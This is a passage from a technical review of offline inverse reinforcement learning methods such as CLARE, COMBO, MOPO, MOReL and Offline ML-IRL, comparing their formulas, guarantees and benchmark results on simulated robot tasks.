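Yue and colleagues presented CLARE at the peer-reviewed International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. No independent group appears to have repeated the original experiments, but researchers have run CLARE as a baseline for their own methods.

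Zeng and colleagues compared CLARE with Offline ML-IRL on three robots, using six seeds and giving both methods the full D4RL transition datasets, which are far larger than those in the original tests. *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (2024) tests CLARE on all four robots with three seeds, but it trains the policy with IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, instead of CLARE's own policy step. It therefore tests CLARE's reward more than the whole algorithm.

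The table shows results with about 5,000 expert steps and medium recordings, as a percentage of the expert's score. The IQL results use a slightly different scale, on which a random policy scores 0.

| Robot | CLARE, original tests | CLARE, Zeng and colleagues | Cloning, Zeng and colleagues | CLARE with IQL | Cloning, same tests as IQL version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 63 | 86 | 80 | 82 | 73 |
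| Half-Cheetah | 46 | 7 | 37 | 32 | 13 |
| Walker2d | 72 | 4 | 43 | 50 | 99 |
| Ant | 75 | not tested | not tested | 69 | 51 |

Both reruns gave CLARE better results on Hopper than Yue and colleagues reported, but worse results on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. Zeng and colleagues report scores of 841 on Half-Cheetah and 237 on Walker2d, which are close to complete failure. The original tests with 50,000 medium pairs gave 4,978 and 3,632.

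Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of diverse data. They argue that when expert demonstrations are scarce, CLARE learns to match the behaviour in all the recordings combined instead of the expert's. This is only partly true, because the weights cannot move a larger share of the target to diverse data than the share of expert points above the bar. CLARE also scored much lower than this explanation implies. A policy that matched the medium recordings on Half-Cheetah would score about 4,700, over five times CLARE's score.

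CLARE scored only 623 on Half-Cheetah even when the transition data included a large set of expert recordings, while Offline ML-IRL reached 11,231 with the same transitions, so a poor dynamics dataset doesn't explain the failure either. One possible cause is the scaling of the error estimates, since one extreme value among a million points could push every expert point below the threshold and set all the weights to zero.

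With 10,000 expert steps and the same transition data, CLARE's scores rose to 2,021 on Half-Cheetah and 3,246 on Walker2d, although the Walker2d runs had a standard deviation of 1,912. This agrees with the original finding that CLARE needs a lot of expert data. But two other Half-Cheetah results for CLARE, including their standard deviations, are identical to two decimal places with 5,000 and 10,000 expert steps, so at least one of each pair is probably a copying error.

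Researchers proposing a new method have little reason to tune competing methods carefully, and Offline ML-IRL has itself scored badly as a baseline. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it reached only 826 on Half-Cheetah, compared with more than 7,600 in every test Zeng and colleagues ran on that robot. The tasks in the later paper also subtract random penalties for unsafe behaviour from the reward, which may explain some of the drop.

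The tests with IQL also included six maze tasks, in which an agent has to reach a fixed goal. On a scale where an expert scores 100, CLARE scored between −3 and 46, behavioural cloning between 16 and 100, and the paper's method between 113 and 155. CLARE was far behind cloning on the smallest maze, but the two were closer on the medium and large mazes.

*Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* attributes CLARE's poor maze results to its tendency to keep the policy near states the expert visited. A maze agent often starts somewhere the expert never went and must find its way to a route the expert took. The paper's own method trains a model that predicts backwards in time and uses it to generate paths from unfamiliar states to the expert's states. CLARE's forward rollouts move away from recorded states, and its reward update lowers the reward on everything in them,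 including any path that leads back to the expert's route.

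## Conservative value methods and how they relate

Before CLARE, offline reinforcement learning already had methods that lower values on generated data and raise them on recorded data. CLARE does the same with rewards. Yue and colleagues call its reward update similar "in spirit" to one of these methods, COMBO. The two formulas are closer than that phrase suggests, which helps in judging attempts to use COMBO within reward learning.

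### CQL lowers values on actions the data lack

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method from 2020, needs recordings with rewards but no dynamics model. Ordinary training moves each value Q(s,a) toward its backup, B̂Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′), where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. CQL adds a penalty. As Yu and colleagues restate it, each iteration minimises

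β { E_s∼data, a∼μ [Q(s,a)] − E_data[Q(s,a)] } + ½ E_data[(Q(s,a) − B̂Q_k(s,a))²].

Q_k is the value function from the previous iteration, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The first average is over recorded states paired with actions drawn from a broad distribution μ, such as one that makes every action equally likely. Minimising it lowers the values of many actions missing from the data. The second average has a minus sign, so minimisation raises the values of recorded actions.

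If the values form a table, setting the derivative to zero shows that each backup changes by

β (1 − μ(a|s) / π_b(a|s)),

where π_b is the behaviour policy, the rule that produced the recordings. Suppose that in one posture the recordings contain a long step 80 per cent of the time, a short step 20 per cent of the time and never a lunge, and μ gives each action a probability of one third. The long step's value rises by 0.58β. The short step's falls by 0.67β, although it is in the recordings, because μ picks it more often than the behaviour policy did. The lunge never appears in the squared term, so a table would lower its value without limit. In a neural network, small training steps and the values of similar actions restrain the fall.

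CQL trains values only at recorded states. If a push leaves the robot in an unrecorded posture, the values there depend on how the network generalises.

### COMBO lowers values on model rollouts

COMBO extends the penalty to states that a dynamics model generates. Its loss is

β { E_ρ[Q(s,a)] − E_data[Q(s,a)] } + ½ E_d_f[(Q(s,a) − B̂Q_k(s,a))²].

Here ρ(s,a) is how often, with discounting, the current policy visits a pair in the dynamics model, and d(s,a) is the pair's frequency in the recorded data. The squared term averages over a mixture of the two,

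d_f(s,a) = f d(s,a) + (1 − f) ρ(s,a),

where f is the share drawn from the recordings. (Yu and colleagues also allow a different policy to generate the rollouts in the mixture.) COMBO's β is one constant for all pairs, whereas CLARE uses the same letter for weights that differ from one recorded pair to the next.

In a table, each pair contributes β(ρ − d)Q + ½d_f(Q − B̂Q_k)² to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

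Q_k+1(s,a) = B̂Q_k(s,a) − β (ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)) / d_f(s,a).

Each backup is therefore lower for state-action pairs that the policy visits more often than they appear in the recordings, and higher for pairs it visits less often.

Because the subtraction happens at every backup, in the tabular case it has the same effect as subtracting β(ρ − d)/d_f from the reward. The reductions accumulate, so with γ at 0.99, a movement that loses 1 at each backup loses 100 in value if the robot repeats it forever.

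CLARE's closed-form reward is (t − p)/(2m), where t is the target frequency, p the frequency in the rollouts and m the frequency in the mix. With β at ½ and the same mix, COMBO's adjustment has the same form, (d − ρ)/(2d_f), where d is the frequency in all the recordings, ρ the frequency in the rollouts and d_f the frequency in the mix. CLARE's target differs from d because it comes mainly from the expert. COMBO also adds its adjustment to a supplied reward, whereas CLARE has no other reward, so its formula must both define good walking and keep the policy near the data.

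The earlier four-pair example shows how this changes the scores. The table uses f = 0.5 for COMBO and zero weights for CLARE.

| State-action pair | All recorded data (d) | Rollouts (ρ) | Mix (d_f) | COMBO's change to each backup | CLARE's reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady stride | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.375 | −0.13β | 0.40 |
| Shuffle | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.350 | +0.86β | −0.29 |
| Recovery from a stumble | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | +0.40β | 0.80 |
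| Lunge | 0 | 0.30 | 0.150 | −2.00β | −1.00 |

Both methods penalise the lunge most, but they treat the stride and the shuffle in opposite ways. Although no expert shuffled, COMBO raises the shuffle's value most because the policy shuffles much less often than shuffling appears in the recordings. It lowers the stride's value slightly because the policy strides a little more often than striding appears in the pooled recordings. Considering one step alone, the supplied reward for the stride must exceed that for the shuffle by at least 0.99β to offset this and give the stride the higher value.

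Every state-action pair found only in rollouts receives a penalty of β/(1 − f), however well the model predicts it. The penalty is 2β when f is 0.5 and 10β when f is 0.9. In practice, Yu and colleagues also add recorded states to ρ, which they found more stable. This brings back some of CQL's penalty on the policy's actions at recorded states.

A value penalty may have an advantage over a low reward at the edge-of-reach states described earlier, where short rollouts end. No reward enters the value estimate at these states, but a value method could still lower the estimate if its penalty includes the last states of its rollouts.

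### What COMBO guarantees

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty's average over the policy's rollouts is never negative. This average grows with f and is zero only if f is zero or the rollouts match the recordings. In the four-pair example, it is 0.44β per step, which would lower the policy's value at the start of a rollout by about 44β when γ is 0.99.

That reduction leads to the first guarantee, which is that for a large enough β, COMBO's estimated value, averaged over the starting states, is no higher than the policy's true average value. With a suitable f, a small β is enough when there is plenty of data or the model is accurate.

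The guarantee covers only the average value at the start, not the value of each state. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COMBO may overestimate values at recorded states. The shuffle's gain of 0.86β is an example. They see this as an advantage over CQL, which can underestimate values at every recorded state.

Yu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for COMBO's average value on the recorded data to be at least as high as CQL's. The condition is that the ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), which compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy, is no larger on average in the model's rollouts than at recorded states. They expect this to hold in practice, but a user cannot check it at states the behaviour policy never visited, because the data don't include that policy's actions there.

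The second guarantee concerns safe improvement. With high probability, the learned policy's true return is at least the behaviour policy's return minus an amount ζ. Leaving out constants,

ζ ≈ [γ / (1 − γ)²] × [f × sampling error + (1 − f) × model error] − βC / (1 − γ).

Sampling error comes from limited recorded data. C is a lower bound on how much more penalty the learned policy receives than the behaviour policy, and the proof assumes it is positive. The fraction f shifts risk between sampling error and model error, so a small f works better when the model is accurate and a large f when it is poor.

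When γ is 0.99, the first factor is 9,900, while the last term is 100βC. If f is 0.5 and both errors are 0.01, the errors contribute about 99, so βC has to be about 1 to cancel them. Increasing β may not be enough, because a larger penalty also pulls the policy toward the recordings, which can shrink C.

The proofs cover finite state and action spaces and don't give a practical value for β. They also don't guarantee a policy close to the best one or to the expert. Doing no worse than the behaviour that produced the mixed data is a weak guarantee if half the recordings come from a controller acting at random. The guarantee uses the supplied reward to measure return, so if that reward is wrong, a policy can satisfy the guarantee and still walk badly. This matters most when COMBO trains on a reward that another part of the program is still learning.

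### Results on new tasks, and what came later

The main evidence for COMBO in 2021 came from tasks that the recorded behaviour didn't solve. Yu and colleagues used the jumping and angled-running tasks described earlier, and added one in which a robot arm had to learn to close a door from recordings of arms trained to open it. They replaced the recorded rewards with rewards for the new tasks and averaged the results over six seeds.

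| Task | Best episode in the data | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half-Cheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,311.9 | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| Robot arm, closing a door | 100% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

MOPO and MOReL also use a dynamics model, but their conservatism depends on estimates of the model's error. CQL uses no model, and its low score on the jumping task suggests that model-generated states were useful there. COMBO's advantage was much smaller on the Ant task, where it beat MOReL by only about 4 per cent. In a door-opening test that used camera images and only expert recordings, COMBO succeeded in 96.7 per cent of attempts, while the other methods never did.

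On standard D4RL tasks, Yu and colleagues claim that their method scores best in 9 of 12 settings. But in their table, behavioural cloning scores 0.8 points higher in one of those nine, Hopper with medium and expert data.

These results depended on a correct reward for the new task. Recordings of a running robot would give an inverse learner no basis for inferring a reward for jumping.

Yu and colleagues chose COMBO's settings without running the policies. For each task, they picked the setting with the lowest penalty term from a small set of options, since a low penalty was a sign that values on generated pairs weren't inflated. This is closer to real offline use than choosing CLARE's uncertainty threshold by true scores. However, they note that no single setting worked across all datasets and that they had no automatic way to match f to the model's error.

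COMBO's results no longer show that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary. MOBILE, the uncertainty-penalising method in the 2024 edge-of-reach tests, scored 115.2 on Walker2d with medium and expert data, compared with 103.3 in COMBO's paper. On Half-Cheetah with medium data, MOBILE scored 74.6 and COMBO scored 54.2. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate papers.

By 2025, researchers were using COMBO as a baseline and looking for other ways to be cautious. Seo and colleagues found that a filter adapted from COMBO worked no better than no filter, and they relied on disagreement between models instead. Ni and colleagues proposed long-horizon training without explicit conservatism. Some work in 2026 still relied on uncertainty estimates. Newer methods still use CQL as a component, including a November 2025 method for inverse learning.

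### Useful unseen states also lose value

Modhe, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* that COMBO lowers values on all rollout data. It penalizes an unseen state even if the model predicts that state accurately and the state leads toward a better result. For the walking robot, the penalty can discourage a successful recovery as much as a lunge that ends in a fall, if neither appears in the recordings.

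Modhe and colleagues' main objection is that COMBO's short rollouts start from recorded states, so they miss more distant states where the model may still be accurate. They generate new starting states by shifting recorded ones in directions that raise or lower the estimated value. They keep the states on which an ensemble of models disagrees moderately, between the 25th and 75th percentiles of disagreement on recorded states. Very high disagreement suggests a bad prediction, and very low disagreement suggests a state too similar to the data.

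On Walker2d with data from a controller's whole training history, the D4RL score rose from 32.1 to 70.9. The researchers had tuned the method on this dataset. With the same settings, it scored higher than their own run of COMBO on only 3 of the other 11 datasets and lower on 8. On Half-Cheetah with medium data, for instance, it scored 41.2 and COMBO scored 62.6.

In the successful case, Modhe and colleagues kept the penalty and applied it to the new states as well, and the average value estimate on the recorded data fell. Their method therefore improved performance by covering more states, with lower estimates than before. This doesn't show that the penalty had been too strong, and it leaves open whether removing the penalty from accurately predicted unseen states would help.

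CLARE's reward update shares the weakness. In both methods, good unseen behaviour can benefit only from its similarity to recorded behaviour or from what follows it. In COMBO, a supplied reward can also favour the unseen behaviour enough to outweigh the penalty.

### COMBO inside maximum-entropy learning

An inverse learner can leave the reward update unchanged and rely on COMBO to make policy training cautious. MOMAX, one of the baselines in CLARE's original tests, does this and scored close to zero on almost every dataset.

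| Robot | Random controller | MOMAX, expert and random data | MOMAX, expert and medium data | MOMAX, expert data only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker2d | 2 | −525 | 20 | 23 |
| Hopper | 18 | 1 | 28 | 35 |
| Ant | −64 | 114 | −33 | 48 |
| Half-Cheetah | −505 | −11 | 0 | 0 |

MOMAX again performed poorly in a test with 10,000 expert and 10,000 medium pairs. Yue and colleagues conclude that methods designed for online inverse learning don't transfer easily to the offline setting.

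The formulas point to a more specific problem with mixed data. Suppose MOMAX's reward update uses the same squared penalty as CLARE's, and both parts of the algorithm use current rollouts in an equal mix. The policy then trains on the sum of the learned reward and COMBO's adjustment. Writing t for the expert's frequency alone, with p for ρ and m for d_f, that sum is

(t − p)/(2m) + β(d − p)/m = (1 + 2β)(t′ − p)/(2m),

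where t′ = (t + 2βd)/(1 + 2β).

In the tabular case, putting COMBO inside ordinary maximum-entropy learning amounts to running CLARE with a constant weight of 2β on every recorded pair. The new target t′ matches CLARE's formula, and the factor 1 + 2β is the Z_β by which CLARE multiplies the reward during policy training. Unlike CLARE, this combination does not distinguish between well-predicted and badly predicted pairs.

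A constant positive weight makes the policy imitate all the recordings. In the four-pair example, β = 0.5 gives combined rewards of 0.33 for the stride, 0.14 for the shuffle, 1.00 for the recovery and −2.00 for the lunge. With β = 1, the shuffle scores 0.57 and the stride only 0.27. COMBO's penalty has therefore moved the shuffle above the stride, even though the learned reward was pushing the policy away from the shuffle.

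When half the recordings come from a random controller, setting β = 0.5 makes one quarter of the target random behaviour, and that share approaches one half as β grows. CLARE's own weights let diverse data make up no more of the target than the share of expert behaviour they removed.

This could explain a poor result with random data but not the failures with expert data alone. When all the data comes from the expert, t and d are the same, so the target is the expert's behaviour for every β. Even if the learned reward were zero everywhere, COMBO's adjustment would still reward the policy for matching the expert. Yet MOMAX scored far below simple behavioural cloning on Walker2d.

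The expert-only failures therefore suggest a problem in training or implementation more than a basic flaw in conservative values. If the learned reward grew much larger than β, the penalty would have little effect. The value function might also fail to keep up with a changing reward. Yue and colleagues' experimental details give no values of β or f for MOMAX, so readers can't check either explanation from the paper. They introduced the baseline "to demonstrate the poor performance of the naive approach", so they had little reason to improve it.

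COMBO can also be hard to reproduce. Modhe and colleagues used an open-source implementation and scored below the published results on 10 of 12 datasets. On Half-Cheetah with medium and expert data, they scored 37.6, compared with the published 90.0. It is not known whether MOMAX used the same implementation. Even these weaker runs did much better than MOMAX, but they used the true reward and much more data, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference.

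### CAMERON adds other sources of experience

*Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) reports success with a similar combination. Its algorithm, CAMERON, also trains its policy with COMBO inside adversarial maximum-entropy learning. CAMERON learns a cost by training a classifier to distinguish expert pairs from other pairs. The cost always lies between 0 and 1, so its scale cannot grow without limit.

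The larger difference is in which data the reward update compares with the expert's. Jarboui and Perchet limit model rollouts to 10 steps because errors accumulate, but they note that such short rollouts poorly represent a policy's long-run behavior. They therefore fill a buffer with equal parts recordings from the non-expert controllers, model rollouts, and samples from a procedure called Idle.

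Idle learns to produce the state-action pairs that a policy would visit later from a given state, without simulating the steps in between. One network learns to distinguish those future pairs from recorded pairs. If it assigns probability C to a pair being a future one, then C/(1 − C) estimates how many times as common the pair is in the policy's future as in the recordings. A second network, the generator, learns to produce pairs in those proportions. In tests on 20 policies, the difference between generated and real future states fell by a factor of two to three during training.

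This procedure avoids compounding prediction errors, but it works by reweighting recorded behaviour, so it cannot reweight a pair that the recordings don't contain. Model rollouts are still needed for new states, where CAMERON's update raises the cost in the same way that ordinary maximum-entropy learning lowers the reward.

Jarboui and Perchet combined D4RL expert demonstrations with the medium and random datasets for three simulated robots, including Ant and Half-Cheetah. CAMERON outperformed two offline imitation methods, ORIL and TGR, on all three. They treat COMBO trained on the true cost as an upper limit, and CAMERON was competitive with it.

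They show these results only as box plots of normalised costs, so an exact comparison with CLARE or MOMAX isn't possible. They also kept the best policy from each of five training runs. An offline user cannot do this without running the candidate policies on the robot, and a method that succeeds briefly before collapsing would still look good.

On Half-Cheetah, removing any of the three sources reduced performance. Removing the non-expert recordings did the least harm, which Jarboui and Perchet attribute to the fact that these recordings don't adapt to the current policy. MOMAX's failure might therefore come partly from relying on short rollouts alone. Short rollouts cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CLARE uses five-step rollouts and scored far higher than MOMAX on the same data.

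### BiCQL-ML turns a value penalty into a reward

Conservative values have a different role in *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025), which uses CQL to learn a reward. It alternates between fitting conservative values to the current reward and fitting a new reward to those values. It has no dynamics model and doesn't train a separate policy.

The values imply a soft policy π_Q, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). Each reward update fits

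r(s,a) ≈ Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s′,a′)).

Without a penalty, this step would learn nothing. The value update fits Q = r + γV, and the reward update solves the same equation for r, so it returns the reward it started with. All the learning has to come from CQL's penalty. In a table, substituting the penalised values into the reward update gives

new r = old r + α (1 − π_Q(a|s) / π_b(a|s)),

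where α is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 80 per cent of the recorded steps are long and 20 per cent are short, while the soft policy chooses each half the time. One round raises the long step's reward by 0.375α and lowers the short step's by 1.5α. The changes stop when the policy's choices match the recorded proportions. Each round builds the value penalty into the reward, so value conservatism here still changes the reward.

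This works for imitation if the recorded data used in the penalty come from an expert. If the pool also contains diverse data, the formula would favour the pooled behaviour, as COMBO's adjustment does. Park's equation fits the reward on all recorded transitions, but the published pseudocode samples only expert transitions. Neither version fits the reward on unrecorded actions. CQL lowers the values of those actions, but the reward network must still extrapolate to them, which was the original problem.

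Park proves that the alternation converges if the combined update shrinks differences between rewards. The proof assumes this condition and doesn't derive it for the robot tasks. It also assumes a reward step that maximises the expert's likelihood for fixed values, but Park notes that this likelihood then has no gradient with respect to the reward. The algorithm uses the regression step instead, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

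The experiments use one or ten expert trajectories on Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML beat behavioural cloning and two imitation methods, DAC and ValueDICE, on every robot except Half-Cheetah, where ValueDICE was slightly ahead. Park reports that with ten trajectories, BiCQL-ML matched or exceeded the other methods on all four robots. The paper gives these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

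Those scores come from policies trained with soft actor-critic in the real simulator, using the finished reward. The policies could collect new experience and correct mistakes about the physics, which MOMAX could not do. The closest comparison is with Yue and colleagues' test of CLARE's reward in online training, not with their offline scores. Park doesn't compare BiCQL-ML with CLARE.

### Why the results differ

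The three attempts at using conservative values share less than their names suggest.

| Method | Where it lowers values | Experience compared with the expert | How researchers measured success | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMAX | Model rollouts | Model rollouts | Offline policy, average over 7 seeds | −525 to 114 |
| CAMERON | Model rollouts | Rollouts, generated future states and non-expert recordings | Offline policy, best of each run | Better than ORIL and TGR |
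| BiCQL-ML | Unrecorded actions at recorded states | None, since it fits the reward to values | New policy trained in the simulator | Best on 3 of 4 robots with one trajectory |

The amount of data also differs. MOMAX trained its dynamics model on 10,000 pairs, while CAMERON used D4RL's medium and random datasets as well as expert demonstrations. More data would improve both the model and the value estimates, which could explain part of CAMERON's advantage over MOMAX. It could not explain CLARE's advantage over MOMAX, because both learned from the same small datasets.

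CLARE also used behavioural cloning, training its policy directly to imitate recorded actions. If MOMAX did not, the comparison tested the effect of behavioural cloning as well as that of conservative rewards. This difference would matter most in the first rounds, when the reward is untrained and gives a value method nothing useful to optimise. COMBO's safe-improvement guarantee helps little at that stage, because improvement is measured by the same unfinished reward.

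CAMERON's results suggest that conservative value estimates can work in inverse learning, at least when the cost is bounded and the comparison data are varied. But CAMERON also raises the cost on model rollouts, so its results don't show that conservative value estimates are enough on their own. BiCQL-ML has no such update, but its success depends on online training after the reward has been learned.

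The table formula suggests a cleaner experiment than comparing whole algorithms. Researchers could run CLARE twice on the same data with the same cloning term, first with its usual weights and then with a constant weight of 2β on every recorded pair. A third run would replace the constant weight with COMBO's value penalty. A difference between the first two runs would come from choosing weights by estimated model error. A difference between the second and third would come from how neural networks learn values and rewards, since the two policies would be the same in a table.

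## Methods that keep caution out of the learned reward

CLARE's reward must both describe good walking and keep the policy where the dynamics model is accurate. A low score can therefore mean either bad behaviour or too little data, and the reward alone doesn't show which. Another design learns a reward only for the expert's goal and puts the caution in the dynamics model or in a separate penalty taken from offline reinforcement learning.

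### Subtracting the estimated model error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy in the dynamics model on the penalised reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ u(s,a),

where u(s,a) estimates the model's error at a state-action pair and λ sets the price of that error.

The penalty reflects how much a wrong prediction can change a policy's future reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the theoretical penalty is 2γ/(1 − γ) per unit of total variation error, the same constant as in CLARE's bound on the return gap. In CLARE's theory, this penalty determines which expert behaviour to give up. MOPO subtracts it from the reward used to train the policy and leaves the original reward unchanged.

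If u is never below the true error, the penalised total is never above the policy's true total. It also falls short of the true total by at most twice the penalty, once for the penalty itself and once because the model may underrate the policy. The policy with the best penalised total, π̂, therefore satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ max over π { J(π) − 2λ ε_u(π) }.

Here J is the total discounted reward in the real environment, and ε_u(π) is the total discounted error estimate along π's model rollouts. The learned policy does almost as well as any policy that stays where the estimates are low.

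The guarantee needs an estimate that never falls below the true error, and no such estimate is available. Yu and colleagues use the largest spread predicted by any network in an ensemble and let the user choose λ. CLARE later adopted the same estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as typically based on disagreement between networks, but the original method did not use disagreement.

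MBPO trains a policy in a learned model much as MOPO does, but without the penalty, so comparing the two comes close to testing the penalty alone. MOPO scored higher in 11 of 12 D4RL settings. On Half-Cheetah with medium and expert data, MOPO scored 63.3 and MBPO scored 9.7. The exception was Hopper with the same kind of data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and behavioural cloning 111.9. Later edge-of-reach tests suggest that some of MOPO's gain came from suppressing bad value estimates at the ends of rollouts, not from avoiding model errors.

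Yu and colleagues also ran MBPO on the jumping and angled-running tasks described earlier, which attach new rewards to old recordings. MBPO scored 2,971 on jumping and 14 on angled running, compared with MOPO's 4,017 and 2,531. These results support keeping caution separate from the learned reward. The error estimates concern the robot's physics, so they can be reused unchanged for a new goal. The penalty weight λ must still match the new reward's scale, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the same penalty a tenth as strong relative to the reward.

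### Ending the rollout

*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff where MOPO uses a graded penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and adds an artificial state called HALT from which no action escapes. The altered dynamics are

- next state = HALT, if (s,a) is unknown or s is already HALT,
- next state drawn from T̂(s′|s,a), otherwise.

Known state-action pairs keep their ordinary reward, and unknown pairs get −κ. In theory, a pair is unknown if the model's error there exceeds a threshold. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, which uses an ensemble of networks. This version measures the distance between every two networks' predicted next states and treats the pair as unknown if the largest distance exceeds the threshold.

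*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes HALT as having a high negative reward. If the robot receives −κ on every step there and γ is 0.99, a single unknown pair leads to a total discounted reward of −100κ. Suppose a recovery from a stumble passes through two badly predicted postures. Under MOPO the robot receives two penalties and keeps walking, whereas under MOReL the first posture sends it to HALT. Yu and colleagues call this a potential benefit of the soft penalty. MOReL's guarantee reflects the same limitation. According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), the guarantee is strong only if the best policy is unlikely to reach an unknown pair early.

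*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both methods originally assumed a known reward function. Inverse learning makes the cutoff harder to set, because ending a rollout punishes a policy only if continuing would have earned more. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in unknown regions and sets all later rewards to zero. That would discourage a robot that earns positive rewards for walking from entering those regions. But a learned reward can be negative for most of what a policy does, in which case the policy would gain by seeking out unknown state-action pairs to end the rollout.

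### A reward fitted under a fixed penalty

Offline ML-IRL, the algorithm that *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* introduced, puts a MOPO-style penalty inside inverse reinforcement learning. It has an outer problem for the reward and an inner problem for the policy:

max over θ of E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ],

where π_θ maximises E_model[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_θ(s_t,a_t) + U(s_t,a_t) + H(π(·|s_t)) ) ].

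The inner problem trains a policy in the dynamics model on the current reward r_θ, an entropy bonus H and the penalty U(s,a). The penalty is a negative number, such as minus the largest predicted spread. The program computes it from the dynamics model before reward learning begins, then keeps it fixed. The outer problem searches for the reward parameters θ that make the resulting policy most likely to choose the expert's recorded actions.

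The program alternates between the two. It runs MOPO for 20 episodes in the model with the reward held fixed, samples one expert trajectory and one model trajectory, and takes a single gradient step on the reward. The direction of that step is

E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ ] − E_model[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ ].

This is the ordinary maximum-entropy update, and CLARE's update reduces to it when all of CLARE's weights are zero. Keeping caution out of the reward therefore still leaves an update that lowers rewards on rollouts. It differs from CLARE's weighted update in that it doesn't use diverse data directly, and estimated model error affects the reward only through the policy that generates the rollouts.

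### Where the model has to be accurate

The update follows the gradient of a simpler objective than the likelihood, and the gap between the two depends on model error only at pairs the expert visits. The derivation starts from the fact that the inner problem's best policy satisfies

log π_θ(a|s) = Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s),

where V_θ(s) is the value of the state before the policy picks an action. Q_θ(s,a) contains the reward, the penalty and γ times the value of the next state that the model predicts. The next term in the sum subtracts γ times the value of the state that the expert really reached. Where the model is right, these two cancel on average. What remains is the total of r_θ + U along the expert's path, minus the value at the start. Zeng and colleagues maximise this remainder in place of the likelihood.

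Where the model is wrong, the values don't cancel, and the leftover is at most

γC_v/(1 − γ) × E_expert[ ‖T − T̂‖₁ ], with C_v = (C_r + C_u + log|A|)/(1 − γ).

C_r and C_u are the largest absolute values of the reward and the penalty, |A| is the number of actions, and ‖T − T̂‖₁ is twice the total variation error. If C_r and C_u are both 1, there are ten actions and γ is 0.99, then an average ‖T − T̂‖₁ of 0.001 allows a gap of about 43. A random policy would have a discounted log-likelihood of about −230, so the bound is informative here. An average error of 0.01 allows a gap of about 426, which makes the bound barely informative.

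The bound shows that the simpler objective is a good substitute for the likelihood, but not that the resulting reward is the one an accurate model would have produced. The likelihood itself uses a policy trained in the learned model, so model errors far from the expert's path can change that policy and, through it, the reward that fits best.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the real performance gap between the learned policy and the expert, and their bound contains a further quantity. It is C, the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit the same pair. With ε_π for the error in imitating the expert's choices and ε_T for the model's error on expert data, the gap is at most

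ε_π/(1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(2ε_T),

where R_max combines the largest reward with the largest entropy bonus. If the learner lunges and the expert never does, C is infinite and the bound is empty. Accuracy along the expert's path is enough only for a learner that stays near the path, and keeping it there is the penalty's task.

MILO, an imitation algorithm that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a guarantee of this kind for the policy. According to Zeng and colleagues, MILO trains in a learned dynamics model and provably avoids drifting away from the data, provided the recordings cover the state-action pairs that the expert visits. MOPO's inequality gives an intuition for such results. When π is the expert's policy, the inequality bounds the loss by 2λ times the estimated error along the expert's rollouts. This bound is small if the recordings cover the expert well, however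 bad the model is elsewhere.

### Results with little expert data

Zeng and colleagues gave Offline ML-IRL 5,000 expert steps and one of three D4RL transition datasets with the rewards hidden. The replay dataset, one of the three, holds every transition a controller generated while training to a medium level of performance. ValueDICE, an imitation method, used only the expert steps.

| Robot | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium and expert | CLARE, medium and expert | ValueDICE | Expert |
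|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 3,350 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 623 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 960 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL came first on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with every transition dataset, but never on Hopper. On Half-Cheetah, the transition data used to learn the dynamics model mattered far more than the number of expert demonstrations. With medium transitions, the method scored 7,690 from a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps and 7,706 from ten. With medium and expert transitions, it scored 10,812 from one trajectory and 11,276 from ten. CLARE needed tens of thousands of expert steps to do well on Half-Cheetah in its original tests.

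These results don't show that using a separate penalty caused the difference in performance. CLARE's near-failures on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d may have had other causes. Zeng and colleagues also took the penalty, its strength and the rollout length from earlier work that had tuned MOPO. They don't report running Offline ML-IRL without the penalty.

The Offline ML-IRL paper tested whether its learned reward could be reused. It learned a reward with the medium and expert transitions, used it to label every transition in the replay dataset, and ran MOPO on the result as if the labels were recorded rewards. Performance was similar to running Offline ML-IRL on the replay data directly. The reward therefore remained useful on data of a different quality from the same robot.

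### The penalty changes the inferred reward

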